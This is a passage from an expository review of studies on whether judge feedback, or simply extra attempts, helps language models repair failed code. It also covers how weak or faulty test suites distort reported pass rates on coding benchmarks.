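Compile and runtime errors look easy to repair in the middle column but hard in the last one, because removing a crash often reveals that the program's logic was also wrong. Timeouts follow the same pattern, with 64 of the 140 ending as wrong answers. Only acceptance affects the score, and by that measure timeouts were, if anything, slightly easier to fix than crashes.

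Billah and Codabux used a cap of five and tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI in C++ on 98 LeetCode and 126 Codeforces problems. ChatGPT solved 70 of the LeetCode problems (71.4%), Gemini 67 and Meta AI 57. Codeforces was much harder, and ChatGPT did best there, solving 34 problems (27.0%).

They report that feedback allowed ChatGPT to solve 12.2% of the LeetCode problems. It would be easy to mistake this figure for a rescue rate, but it is a share of all 98 problems, which makes it 12 problems. If the total of 70 includes them, as the procedure implies, ChatGPT solved 58 problems on its first attempt and failed 40. Its rescue rate was then 12 out of 40, or 30%. The same calculation shows how much less the retries helped on Codeforces:

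| ChatGPT, K = 5 | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 98 | 126 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 58 (59.2%) | 28 (22.2%) |
| Solved within five attempts | 70 (71.4%) | 34 (27.0%) |
| Rescue rate | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 98 (6%) |

The Codeforces failures were probably harder on average, and the two sites also differ in format and feedback, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one cause.

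To check whether five attempts were enough, Billah and Codabux repeated one Codeforces contest with a cap of ten, and the results didn't change. The contest had seven problems, one of which had already been solved. Five extra attempts at each of the other six give a model 30 more tries. Even with a 2% chance of success on each try, a model would probably solve none of them. The pilot rules out a large benefit from extra attempts on those problems, but it is weak evidence about smaller benefits or other problems.

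### Ten attempts at 32 hard problems

Zhang and Kothari make the largest claims for retries on LeetCode. They compared two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with two models that do not write out extended reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each model first had one attempt in Python and one in Java at each of 450 randomly selected problems, 150 per difficulty level. The best score was o4-mini's 89.1% in Python.

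They then picked the 32 problems that the models had failed most often, 26 of them hard and 6 medium, and ran the retry procedure on these with a cap of ten. All four models solved more problems than they had with one attempt. The reasoning models kept improving over many attempts, while the other two often levelled off after one or two. Zhang and Kothari conclude that reasoning models are better at interpreting feedback and acting on it.

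They also report how often the models fixed each type of error. "Fixed" here means that the next program passed more tests than the one before it:

| Verdict | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | none occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Runtime error | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |
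| Memory limit exceeded | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Wrong answers and timeouts made up 95% of all failures. According to the paper, models repair syntax and runtime errors easily but struggle with faulty logic and slow algorithms. The claim about runtime errors is true only of the Python programs. In Java, GPT-4.1-mini fixed none of its ten runtime errors, and the other three models together fixed four of seven.

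### What the choice of problems does to the gain

DeepSeek-R1 shows most clearly why the gain on these 32 problems needs care. It had solved 84.0% of the 450 problems in Python, second only to o4-mini. On the chosen 32, its single-attempt score was 0% in both languages, below the two models that it had beaten by 8 and 12 points on the full set:

| Python results | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
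|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One attempt, 450 problems | 89.1% | 84.0% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| One attempt, chosen 32 | 31.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Failed attempts during retries | 91 | 131 | 248 | 257 |
| Wrong answers "fixed" | 52% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

The problems were selected for failure, so low single-attempt scores were guaranteed. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, and a model that simply tries again will solve some of the problems without feedback. DeepSeek-R1 had failed each of these 32 problems twice, once per language. In the worked example with 100 problems, a third attempt without feedback would solve 15% of the problems the model had failed twice, and ten further attempts would solve 45%. Compared with the starting score of 0%, that would look like a large gain from iterative repair.

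The bias in the actual experiment may be smaller. Zhang and Kothari ranked problems by failures across four models and two languages, and a problem that nearly every model fails is probably hard. Together the models had passed on only 31 of 256 attempts at the chosen problems. Still, the size of the bias is unknown, though new attempts would be a simple way to measure it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, had the same difficulty with 148 cases selected for their ambiguous results on four attempts. It ran four more attempts on each case and checked whether the pattern held in the new attempts alone. For the LeetCode problems, one new attempt by each model, at the settings of the retry run, would have given a fair starting score.

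The selection also makes the gain look larger than it would be on a full benchmark. In the runs used to choose the sampling settings, DeepSeek-R1's best score within ten attempts was 68.8%, or 22 of 32 problems. Adding 22 solved problems to its Python total on the full set of 450 would raise its score from 84% to about 89%.

### Temperature, and what counts as fixed

Trial runs with DeepSeek-R1 suggest that little of the gain comes from the different sampling settings used for single attempts (temperature 0.1, top-p 0.95) and retries (temperature 0.9, top-p 0.3). With up to ten attempts and top-p at 0.3, the model solved 62.5% of the problems at a temperature of 0.1 and 68.8% at 0.9, a difference of two problems. At a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.9, close to the single-attempt settings, it still solved 56.2%, or 18 problems.

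Temperature had a clearer effect on the number of attempts needed. With top-p at 0.3, the median was 9 attempts at the low temperature and 4 at the high one, so at least four of the 20 problems were solved only on the ninth or tenth attempt at the low temperature. Zhang and Kothari chose a cap of ten attempts because success levelled off after the eighth in a trial with ten problems, but at this low-temperature setting the score was still rising when the cap was reached.

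The definition of "fixed" is a bigger problem for the conclusions about error types. LeetCode stops at the first failed test, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the number of passed tests mostly reflects where the first failure comes. A revision that still fails test 99 counts as no progress even if it repairs several later faults, while one that passes test 99 and fails test 100 counts as a fix even if it breaks everything after that.

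For example, DeepSeek-R1 made ten attempts at a problem called *Longest Special Path II*, and every program timed out. The fifth program passed 99.85% of the tests, and the other nine each passed 99.56%. Under the definition, the fifth program counts as having fixed the fourth's timeout, even though it also timed out and the sixth was back at 99.56%. The model rearranged its code between attempts, replacing a loop over part of a path with a loop over a stored list, but the worst-case running time stayed proportional to the square of the input size.

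The fix rates are also calculated per failure, not per problem. A problem that is hard to fix can add a failure at every attempt, while one fixed on the first retry adds only one. This lowers the rates for the verdicts that hard-to-fix problems tend to produce. It also lowers the rates for weaker models, because more of their attempts go to problems they never solve.

In a separate test on 200 problems, Zhang and Kothari added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to optimize the time complexity of its algorithm. The number of Java solutions that timed out fell substantially for all four models. The feedback after a timeout contains the same sentence, so some of the timeouts that the models repaired might never have occurred if the first prompt had included it.

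### What survives

DeepSeek-R1 can solve many of the problems it failed at first if it gets ten attempts and the judge's messages. The choice of temperature does not explain this result. The loose definition of "fixed" does not explain it either, because success within ten attempts requires full acceptance.

The reasoning models also did much better overall. In Python, o4-mini made 91 failed attempts across the 32 problems and DeepSeek-R1 made 131, against about 250 for each of the other two models. The cause is less certain, because a model with a higher chance of success on every attempt will keep solving problems for longer, whether or not it uses feedback well. The fix rates for wrong answers, 52% and 60% for the reasoning models against 24% and 29% for the others, come closer to measuring repair because they start from a failed program, but the weaker models' rates include many more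 repeated failures on the same problems.

The ranking of error types has even weaker support. Java compile errors were nearly always followed by progress, but there were only 17 of them, and in the results of Liu and colleagues, programs that stopped crashing often went on to give wrong answers.

None of these results separates the effect of feedback from the effect of having ten attempts. If DeepSeek-R1 had an 11% chance of solving each of the 32 problems on any attempt, ten independent attempts without feedback would on average solve 1 − 0.89¹⁰ of them, or 68.8%, the same as its best score with feedback. Zhang and Kothari did not test resampling without feedback, which would have shown whether its chance per attempt was near 11%.

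## Whether the feedback or the extra attempt causes the gain

If a model fails a problem, sees the judge's message and then passes, it is natural to conclude that the message helped. The argument has three premises:

1. The model's first program failed.
2. The model then saw the failed program and the judge's message.
3. The model's next program passed.

Even when all three premises are true, the model may not have used the message, because its next program might have passed anyway. For example, a model that hard-coded two rounds of addition for *Add Digits* could write a correct loop on its second try by luck. Concluding that the model used the message requires a fourth premise, that it would have failed again without the message, and the retry procedure doesn't test this.

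Blind resampling does test it, as long as the model gets the same number of attempts, or the same number of generated tokens, as in the run with feedback. The gain over a single attempt then splits into two parts:

S_feedback − S_first = (S_blind − S_first) + (S_feedback − S_blind)

Each S is a share of problems solved. The first bracket is the gain from extra attempts alone. The second is what the feedback adds, and it can be negative.

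### Equal budgets on APPS and HumanEval

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with resampling for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used HumanEval and 300 Python problems from APPS, including 180 from "interview", one of the three APPS levels.

The attempts form a repair tree. The model first writes several independent programs for a problem. For each one that fails, the model sees the program and its error message and writes one or more repairs, each with a short explanation of the fault. A tree with n initial programs and r repairs of each contains n + nr programs, so the fair baseline is pass@k with k = n + nr.

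GPT-4's results on APPS depended on how the programs were divided between initial attempts and repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, 20 programs in all, its pass rate was 1.05 times its pass@20, the pass rate from 20 independent samples. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, 22 in all, its pass rate was 0.97 times its pass@22. If independent sampling solved 60% of the problems, the first setup would solve 63% and the second about 58%.

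Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the initial programs. Ten programs are more likely than one to include something close to a correct solution, and ten repairs of a hopeless program are mostly wasted. The usual retry procedure also starts from a single program, so it may have the same weakness. The 0.97 doesn't apply to it directly, however, because the ten repairs in the tree all start from the same failed program, while each retry repairs the previous attempt.

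GPT-4's best tree beat resampling by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. Its gain reached 34% on competition-level problems, but a relative gain of that size can still mean few extra problems solved when the pass rate is low.

Measuring the budget in programs slightly favors repair, because it doesn't count the explanations the model must also write. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the budget measured in generated tokens, and the overall trends stayed the same.

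They also tested whether poor explanations were holding repair back. They recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two people explaining each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation:

| Share of repairs that passed | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's explanations | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
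| Human explanations | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

Both rows used the same failed programs and the same number of repairs, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human explanations. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can use an accurate diagnosis. But some of the human explanations proposed a large change to the program, which gives GPT-4 part of the solution, unlike a judge's message. The experiment also had no resampling arm, so it does not show whether repair with human help would beat fresh attempts.

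### When the failed program gets in the way

Feedback usually combines the failed program with information about why it failed. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two with a placebo, as in a drug trial. The test used 378 short Python exercises from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model made one attempt and then, if it failed, up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8. The conditions differed only in what followed the original prompt on a retry:

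- **Blind resampling:** nothing.
- **Failure notice:** the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- **Test feedback:** the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value.
- **Reflection:** the same test feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

| Tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
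| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with test feedback than with a single attempt, but 18.3 points higher with blind resampling. The feedback itself therefore lowered the score by 6.1 points relative to resampling. Without the resampling arm, an experimenter would have reported the 12.2-point gain as a benefit of feedback.

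The loss came from showing the model its failed program. Moving from blind resampling to the failure notice lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6.1 and 6.9 points, both statistically significant drops. Adding the real test results to the notice changed the scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them statistically significant. The largest model scored similarly in all four conditions. Reflection scored highest, by 0.8 points (about three tasks), but used two and a half times as many output tokens as resampling.

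Verma attributes the loss to anchoring: a model shown its failed program tends to edit it instead of starting over. Verma compared the text of consecutive programs and found that between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Asking the model for a diagnosis first reduced the near-copies by about a third.

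A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks, which had no measurable effect on the scores. This evidence is indirect, because the examples were added to first attempts, not retries. The loss also appeared when Verma ran the smallest model at full numerical precision and when Verma tested another model family, DeepSeek-Coder. In that family, test feedback scored 11.4 points below resampling at 1.3 billion parameters and 2.9 points below at 6.7 billion, though the second difference could be due to chance.

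Copying does little harm when the failed program is nearly right. In *Add Digits*, changing the two rounds to three gives a correct program, because no permitted input needs more than three. A program built on the wrong algorithm has nothing worth keeping. Anchoring should therefore hurt stronger models less. Consistent with this, Verma found a correlation of 0.96 between the first-attempt score and the effect of showing the failed program across six model configurations.

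Part of this correlation arises because a weaker model has more failures on which to lose points. Dividing each loss by the share of tasks the model failed at first removes that effect. The loss is then between 14% and 18% of the failures for the four weakest configurations, with no clear trend among them, and 11% and 7% for the two strongest. So anchoring seems to matter less for better models, but the evidence comes from only two configurations.

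Another placebo experiment disagrees about the value of the test results. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts:

| What the model saw on a retry | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Failed program only | 8 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
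| Failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Original prompt only (blind resampling) | 26 |

In this experiment, real information clearly helped more than a placebo in the same format, although the direction reversed in a small separate sample of problems. The cases were also harder for the models than Verma's, because eight samples had already failed, and a concrete counterexample may matter most in such cases. Both experiments found that, for models this small, the information at best made up for the harm of showing the failed program, and feedback did not beat resampling.

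### GPT-4 on LeetCode

Hou and Ji got the opposite result with a much stronger model. They gave GPT-4 up to five attempts at each of 84 LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. In one arm, they repeated the original prompt without the error messages. In another, they passed on LeetCode's message after each failure. In a third, the model also had a code interpreter, a Python environment where it could run its program on the sample tests before submitting. After a wrong answer, they added the failing test to the ones it was told to check.

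| Problems solved in Python | Repeated prompt | Feedback | Feedback and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 35 of 84 | 35 of 84 | 47 of 84 |
| Within five attempts | 43 of 84 (51%) | 53 of 84 (63%) | 61 of 84 (73%) |
| Easy, within five | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium, within five | 58% | 78% | 86% |
| Hard, within five | 15% | 19% | 33% |
| Rescue rate | 8 of 49 (16%) | 18 of 49 (37%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |

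The comparison between the first two arms is well designed. Hou and Ji used the same first programs in both, so both arms started with the same 49 failures. Retries with feedback then solved ten more of these problems than retries without it, and luck on the first attempt cannot explain that gap.

With the interpreter, GPT-4 solved 12 more problems on the first attempt, before LeetCode had returned any message. On later attempts, it fixed about the same share of its failures as it did with feedback alone. Those failures were probably harder on average, so the interpreter may have helped with repairs too. But much of the gap between 43 and 61 problems comes from debugging before submission, which doesn't count as an attempt.

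Even the ten-problem gap between the first two arms could be due to chance. How often chance would produce a gap this large depends on how many problems both arms rescued, which the totals don't show. If feedback rescued all eight problems that repetition did, plus ten more, it would happen about once in 500 experiments. If the two arms rescued entirely different problems, it would happen about once in 13.

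### Why the results conflict

GPT-4 did better with feedback than with repetition even without the interpreter, so the interpreter cannot explain the disagreement with Verma. Model strength is a more plausible explanation. Arimbur compared five-attempt repair with five independent samples on HumanEval for four models. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved five more problems by resampling. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more by repair, Llama 4 Scout solved six more by repair, and Qwen3 32B solved the same number with both methods. These results fit the explanation, but the differences are small, and Arimbur ran repair at a temperature of 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the two methods differed in more than the feedback.

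Model strength cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4. On APPS, its best repair tree beat resampling by 8%, while on LeetCode it solved 23% more problems with feedback than with repetition (53 against 43). The two teams used different versions of GPT-4, and their comparisons also differed in other ways.

One of these is how much the repeated attempts varied. Olausson and colleagues drew independent samples at a temperature of 0.8. Hou and Ji did not specify their temperature or whether each repeat began a new conversation. If the earlier programs were still in context, the repeated attempts were not blind and could have been anchored to those programs too. Most of the gain from repetition came on the second attempt, as one would expect if GPT-4 kept writing similar programs. When Hou and Ji told GPT-4 to write five different solutions in one reply, it solved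 40 problems, three fewer than with repetition. Those five solutions were not independent, though, since the earlier ones were in context when the model wrote the later ones.

Stronger models may also gain less from resampling because their remaining failures are more stubborn. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, collected tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in six attempts with ordinary feedback. They then compared six fresh samples with six attempts using a richer kind of feedback, in which the failed program carries notes showing the values its variables took on a failing test. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the results were:

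| Model size | Tasks | Solved by fresh samples | Solved with variable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 320 | 84 (26%) | 93 (29%) |
| 14 billion | 258 | 64 (25%) | 85 (33%) |
| 32 billion | 222 | 45 (20%) | 63 (28%) |
| 72 billion | 214 | 34 (16%) | 58 (27%) |

As the models grew, fresh samples solved a smaller share of the tasks the models had first failed, while the share solved with feedback stayed roughly level. Adnan and Kuhn suggest this is because larger models fail fewer tasks, so the remaining ones are harder, and because a capable model asked again without feedback tends to write the same wrong program. Both effects would help make feedback look better for GPT-4 than for Verma's small models.

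Problem difficulty does not consistently predict how much feedback helps. In Hou and Ji's experiment, feedback made the most difference on medium problems, where retrying with it solved 12 of 20 failed problems and retrying without it solved 5. On hard problems, the counts were 3 and 2 of 25. Yet Olausson and colleagues found larger relative gains on harder problems. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, fresh samples solved 29 of 449 tasks and retries with their richer feedback solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback may help most when the model's first program is wrong but close to correct, which depends on the model as well as the problem's difficulty label.

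The best-supported explanation is therefore that GPT-4 started from better programs than Verma's models did and gained less from being asked again. None of these experiments varies model strength and sample diversity separately on LeetCode problems, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### How much a message can tell the model

Feedback can help only if the message narrows down what is wrong. Adnan and Kuhn measure this narrowing in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose 1,000 corrections are equally likely and exactly one is right. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the model tries one and learns only that it failed, 999 remain, and the uncertainty has fallen by log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits.

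The program's actual output can reveal more than a bare verdict, and the values of its variables during the run can reveal more again. In symbols, if L is the location of the fault, b the verdict, y the output and τ the record of the run, then for a given program and test

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I is the number of bits that the second item reveals about the first, on average. The inequalities hold because the run determines the output and the output determines the verdict. LeetCode's wrong-answer message includes y, while its timeout message offers little beyond the verdict. These are upper limits, and a model may fail to use what a message contains.

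More detail changed what the models wrote. On BigCodeBench, 28% of ordinary repairs were exact copies of the failed program, compared with 8% when the model was given the variable values. On LiveCodeBench, the extra detail brought no gain, even on the tests whose inputs the model was shown. A record of the run can expose a wrong loop condition, but it helps much less when the model has misread the problem or chosen an unsuitable algorithm, because the program then correctly carries out a mistaken plan.

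Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FeedbackEval*, compared six kinds of message directly. They assembled 3,914 faulty programs from 572 tasks and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to repair them. The table gives the average success rate after one repair:

| Message | Content | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Expert review, test results, code-checker warnings and the minimal message | 63.6% |
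| Expert review | Advice from a language model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | Failing tests and expected outcomes | 57.9% |
| Minimal | A fixed statement that the code is wrong, with a request to fix it | 53.1% |
| Compiler | Warnings from a code checker | 49.2% |
| Skilled review | Advice from a language model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |

The minimal message works as a placebo, much like Verma's failure notice. It led to repairs in 53.1% of cases, and the test results, the closest equivalent to a judge's message, raised that rate by only 4.8 points. Two kinds of message did worse than the placebo, probably because style warnings and mistaken advice pointed the models away from the real fault. The expert review did best, but its writer had the answer, which no judge's message provides.

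These rates probably overstate how well models repair their own failures. Dai and colleagues made many of the faulty programs by inserting mistakes into correct ones, so a small edit was often enough to repair them, and staying close to the faulty program was an advantage. They also had no resampling arm, so their results rank the messages but don't show whether any of them beats a fresh attempt.

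### Current models

No published study appears to compare a judge's feedback with blind resampling at an equal budget, using interview problems and the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest experiments each lack one part of this design. Zhang and Kothari tested reasoning models on LeetCode problems but had no resampling arm. Arimbur had one but left out both Gemini models and ran Qwen3 with reasoning turned off. Dai and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1, which had an average repair rate of 63.4%, the highest of their five models, but they didn't measure how often it would have succeeded from scratch.

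The most extensive budget-matched test of current models concerns a related question. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) examined techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure, using Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models with four, eight or sixteen calls per task. The techniques included self-criticism, review by a second model, and repeated correction from a code checker's warnings. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n programs and a ranking rule picks one.

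On 155 contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs, no technique detectably changed the share of correct programs compared with either best-of-n or a single attempt. The margin of error was about six points, so smaller effects remain possible. Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved the quality they targeted over a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n on the main measure of that quality, one was better by more than the margin of error, 22 were worse by more than the margin, and 43 were within it. Chance alone would produce about one or two such wins in 66 comparisons.

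This is the same pattern as Verma's 12.2 points, now in current models. Most of the apparent gain disappears once the baseline gets the same number of calls. This doesn't settle the question about online judges, because self-criticism and style warnings contain no failing test from a judge, and best-of-n has to choose its program without knowing which one the judge would accept.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

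Both arms should start from the same first programs, as they did in Verma's experiment and in two of Hou and Ji's arms. The arms' results can then differ only on problems that those programs fail.

The conditions being compared should also have the same budget, and the number of attempts is a crude measure of it. In a study of mathematics problems, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used a more exact measure, counting every token a model generated, including its criticism of its own answers. It compared each technique with a baseline that used the same number of tokens to sample repeatedly and took the most common answer. None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable advantage over the baseline, and ten showed a reliable loss. With an online judge, the baseline would be the share of problems solved by at least one sample, given the same number of tokens.

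For reasoning models, the token count has to include the tokens they generate before answering. Arimbur's total for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HumanEval was 121,000 tokens without them and about 489,000 with them. If the budget is meant to reflect cost, the count should also include input tokens, because a prompt that contains every earlier failure grows with each attempt, while a resampling prompt stays the same length.

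Both arms should also use the same sampling settings on retries. The temperature has to be above zero, because retries at zero returned identical programs in Verma's early trials. If the model can run code before submitting in one arm, it needs the same access in the other, with the same sample tests and limit on runs. Both arms should submit every program to the same judge and stop at the first acceptance.

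A third arm, in which the model sees its failed program and is told only that it failed, would separate the effect of seeing that program from the effect of the judge's message. Without this arm, a tie between feedback and resampling could mean that the message doesn't help, or that it helps only enough to offset the harm from anchoring on the failed program, as in İşcan's results.

The experiment also needs enough failures, which are hard to get with strong models. OpenAI's o4-mini failed only 49 of Zhang and Kothari's 450 LeetCode problems in Python. GPT-4 also began with 49 failures in Hou and Ji's comparison, where even a gap of ten problems may have been chance.

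## Why a program that passes every test can still be wrong

Some programs pass every test on an online judge without solving the problem. Faulty tests can also reject a program that is right.

A correct, general solution produces the right output within the time and memory limits for every input the specification allows, not just for the tested inputs or small ones.

For *Add Digits*, tests could in principle prove a program correct, because a computer can try all two billion permitted inputs. Most problems allow far too many inputs for that. A common interview problem asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list of 1 to 100,000 integers, each between −10,000 and 10,000. There are 20,001^100,000 lists of the maximum length, a number with more than 430,000 digits. Even several hundred tests cover almost none of these, so whether they catch a mistake depends heavily on which lists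 they include.

### Two programs that plausible tests would accept

Here is one attempt at the largest-sum problem:

```python
def largest_sum(nums):
    best = current = 0
    for x in nums:
        current = max(0, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. A program keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and returns the highest total it reached. For [2, −5, 4, 3] it correctly returns 4 + 3 = 7. For [−3] it returns 0, but the answer is −3, because the sum must include at least one number. The program fails on all lists that contain only negative numbers and on no others, so it passes any set of tests that lacks such a list.

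The list [−3] always exposes this mistake, but random tests would probably miss it. A random list of ten numbers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being entirely negative, so a hundred such lists would have only about a 9% chance of exposing the mistake. Longer random lists would expose it even less often.

A second attempt has the opposite strengths:

```python
def largest_sum(nums):
    best = nums[0]
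    for i in range(len(nums)):
        total = 0
        for j in range(i, len(nums)):
            total += nums[j]
            best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

This program computes the right answer for every permitted list by trying every possible start and end. For 1,000 numbers, that takes about 500,000 additions, which Python finishes in a fraction of a second. For 100,000 numbers, it takes about 5 billion, which would take Python many minutes. If the longest test has 1,000 numbers, the judge will accept a program that is far too slow for the largest permitted inputs.

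### What test errors do to the score

A false positive is a wrong or too slow program that the tests accept. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Let p now stand for the share of a model's programs that are correct, a for the chance that the tests accept a wrong program, and b for the chance that they reject a correct one. Correct programs that pass make up p(1 − b) of the total, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − p)a, so

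observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs and reject 2% of correct ones. If 600 of a model's 1,000 programs are correct, the tests accept 588 of those and 20 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 97% of the accepted programs are correct. If only 100 are correct, the tests accept 98 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted programs are correct.

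| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 29% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 69% |
| 60% | 60.8% | 97% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 99.7% |

The same tests therefore overstate the number of solved problems more when the problems are hard, because most programs are wrong. In the first row, the model appears to solve more than three times as many problems as it actually solves.

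For strong models, the observed rate is too low. With these values of a and b, this happens whenever the true rate is above a/(a + b), or 71%. Even a perfect model would have an average observed rate of only 98%. As more models pass over 90% of their attempts, false negatives become a bigger problem than false positives.

Test errors also shrink the observed gap between two models. If a and b are the same for both, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.93 here.

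The value of *a* depends on both the tests and the mistakes a model makes. A test suite without an all-negative list accepts every program with the first fault above, though it may catch most other faults. The average value of *a* can therefore be low even when one common mistake always passes the tests.

Allowing more attempts gives wrong programs more chances to pass. If a model cannot solve a problem and each of its wrong programs has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is smaller if the model keeps making the same mistake and the tests catch it. Tests therefore need to be better when the attempt cap is high, or k in pass@k is large, than when the model gets a single attempt.

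### AlphaCode's audit

Many experimenters don't use the platform's own judge. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad and university contest problems, points out that Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often users can submit. Experimenters who want to run thousands of programs therefore copy the tests they can see, or generate new ones.

Tests copied from Codeforces systematically leave out long inputs. When Li, Choi and colleagues collected Codeforces problems for the CodeContests dataset, they found that the site cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). That length fits perhaps a hundred numbers, so the copied tests would rarely catch a slow program like the second one above.

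Li and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests by altering existing inputs, for example by adding one to a number or swapping characters in a string. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output.

To check the result, they picked 50 problems from each dataset that one of their models had "solved", and examined one accepted program per problem by hand:

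| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, before the changes | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after the changes | 204 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages are shares of accepted programs, so they are not estimates of a. Before the changes, 31 of 50 programs were wrong (62%), and afterward 2 of 50 were (4%). That drop is far too large to be chance, although the Wilson interval for the 4% extends to about 13%. Part of the improvement may come from removing the problems with the weakest tests.

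People usually quote the 4% figure, but the last column matters just as much for problems with time limits. Nearly half of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow. This is probably because changing a few numbers or characters in a short input produces another short input, which a slow program can still handle in time.

The audit's conditions also made it unusually hard for the tests to catch wrong programs. The model had only about a billion parameters and got 10,000 tries per problem on APPS and a million on CodeContests, so wrong programs had many chances to pass. The 60% for APPS therefore can't be applied to GPT-4's results in the repair experiment by Olausson and colleagues, because GPT-4 is a stronger model and had far fewer tries.

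### Correct programs that fail

The added tests also introduced errors. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the dataset's supposedly correct Python solutions against its tests. Of the 122 test problems that had such solutions, 35 had at least one that failed. The share of correct programs that fail could be much lower, since a single failure was enough to count a problem.

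Brown and colleagues found two causes. One is that some problems have several right answers for the same input, but the tests accept only one. For example, if the largest-sum problem asked for the numbers themselves instead of their sum, [5, −9, 5] would have two right answers, the first 5 and the last.

The other cause is altered inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the problem allows only positive numbers. In the largest-sum problem, an empty list would break the rules. The slow program above is correct on every permitted list but would crash on an empty one, while the faulty program would return 0 and might well pass.

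Checking that 30 correct programs give the same output doesn't reliably remove forbidden inputs, because all 30 may happen to handle such an input the same way while another correct program handles it differently.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, measured a and b directly for five sets of tests. They took 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions each, half of them correct and half incorrect according to the official judge. In the table, a is the share of officially incorrect programs that the tests accepted, and b is the share of officially correct programs that they rejected. The last column applies the formula to a model with a true pass rate of 60%:

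| Tests | a | b | Observed rate if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 35% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 44% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 48% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 49% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 53% |

False negatives were the bigger problem in every set, and Zhou and colleagues say invalid inputs often caused them. With the CodeContests tests, a ten-point gap between two models would shrink to less than five. The exact figures may not apply to language models, whose mistakes can differ from those of human contestants.

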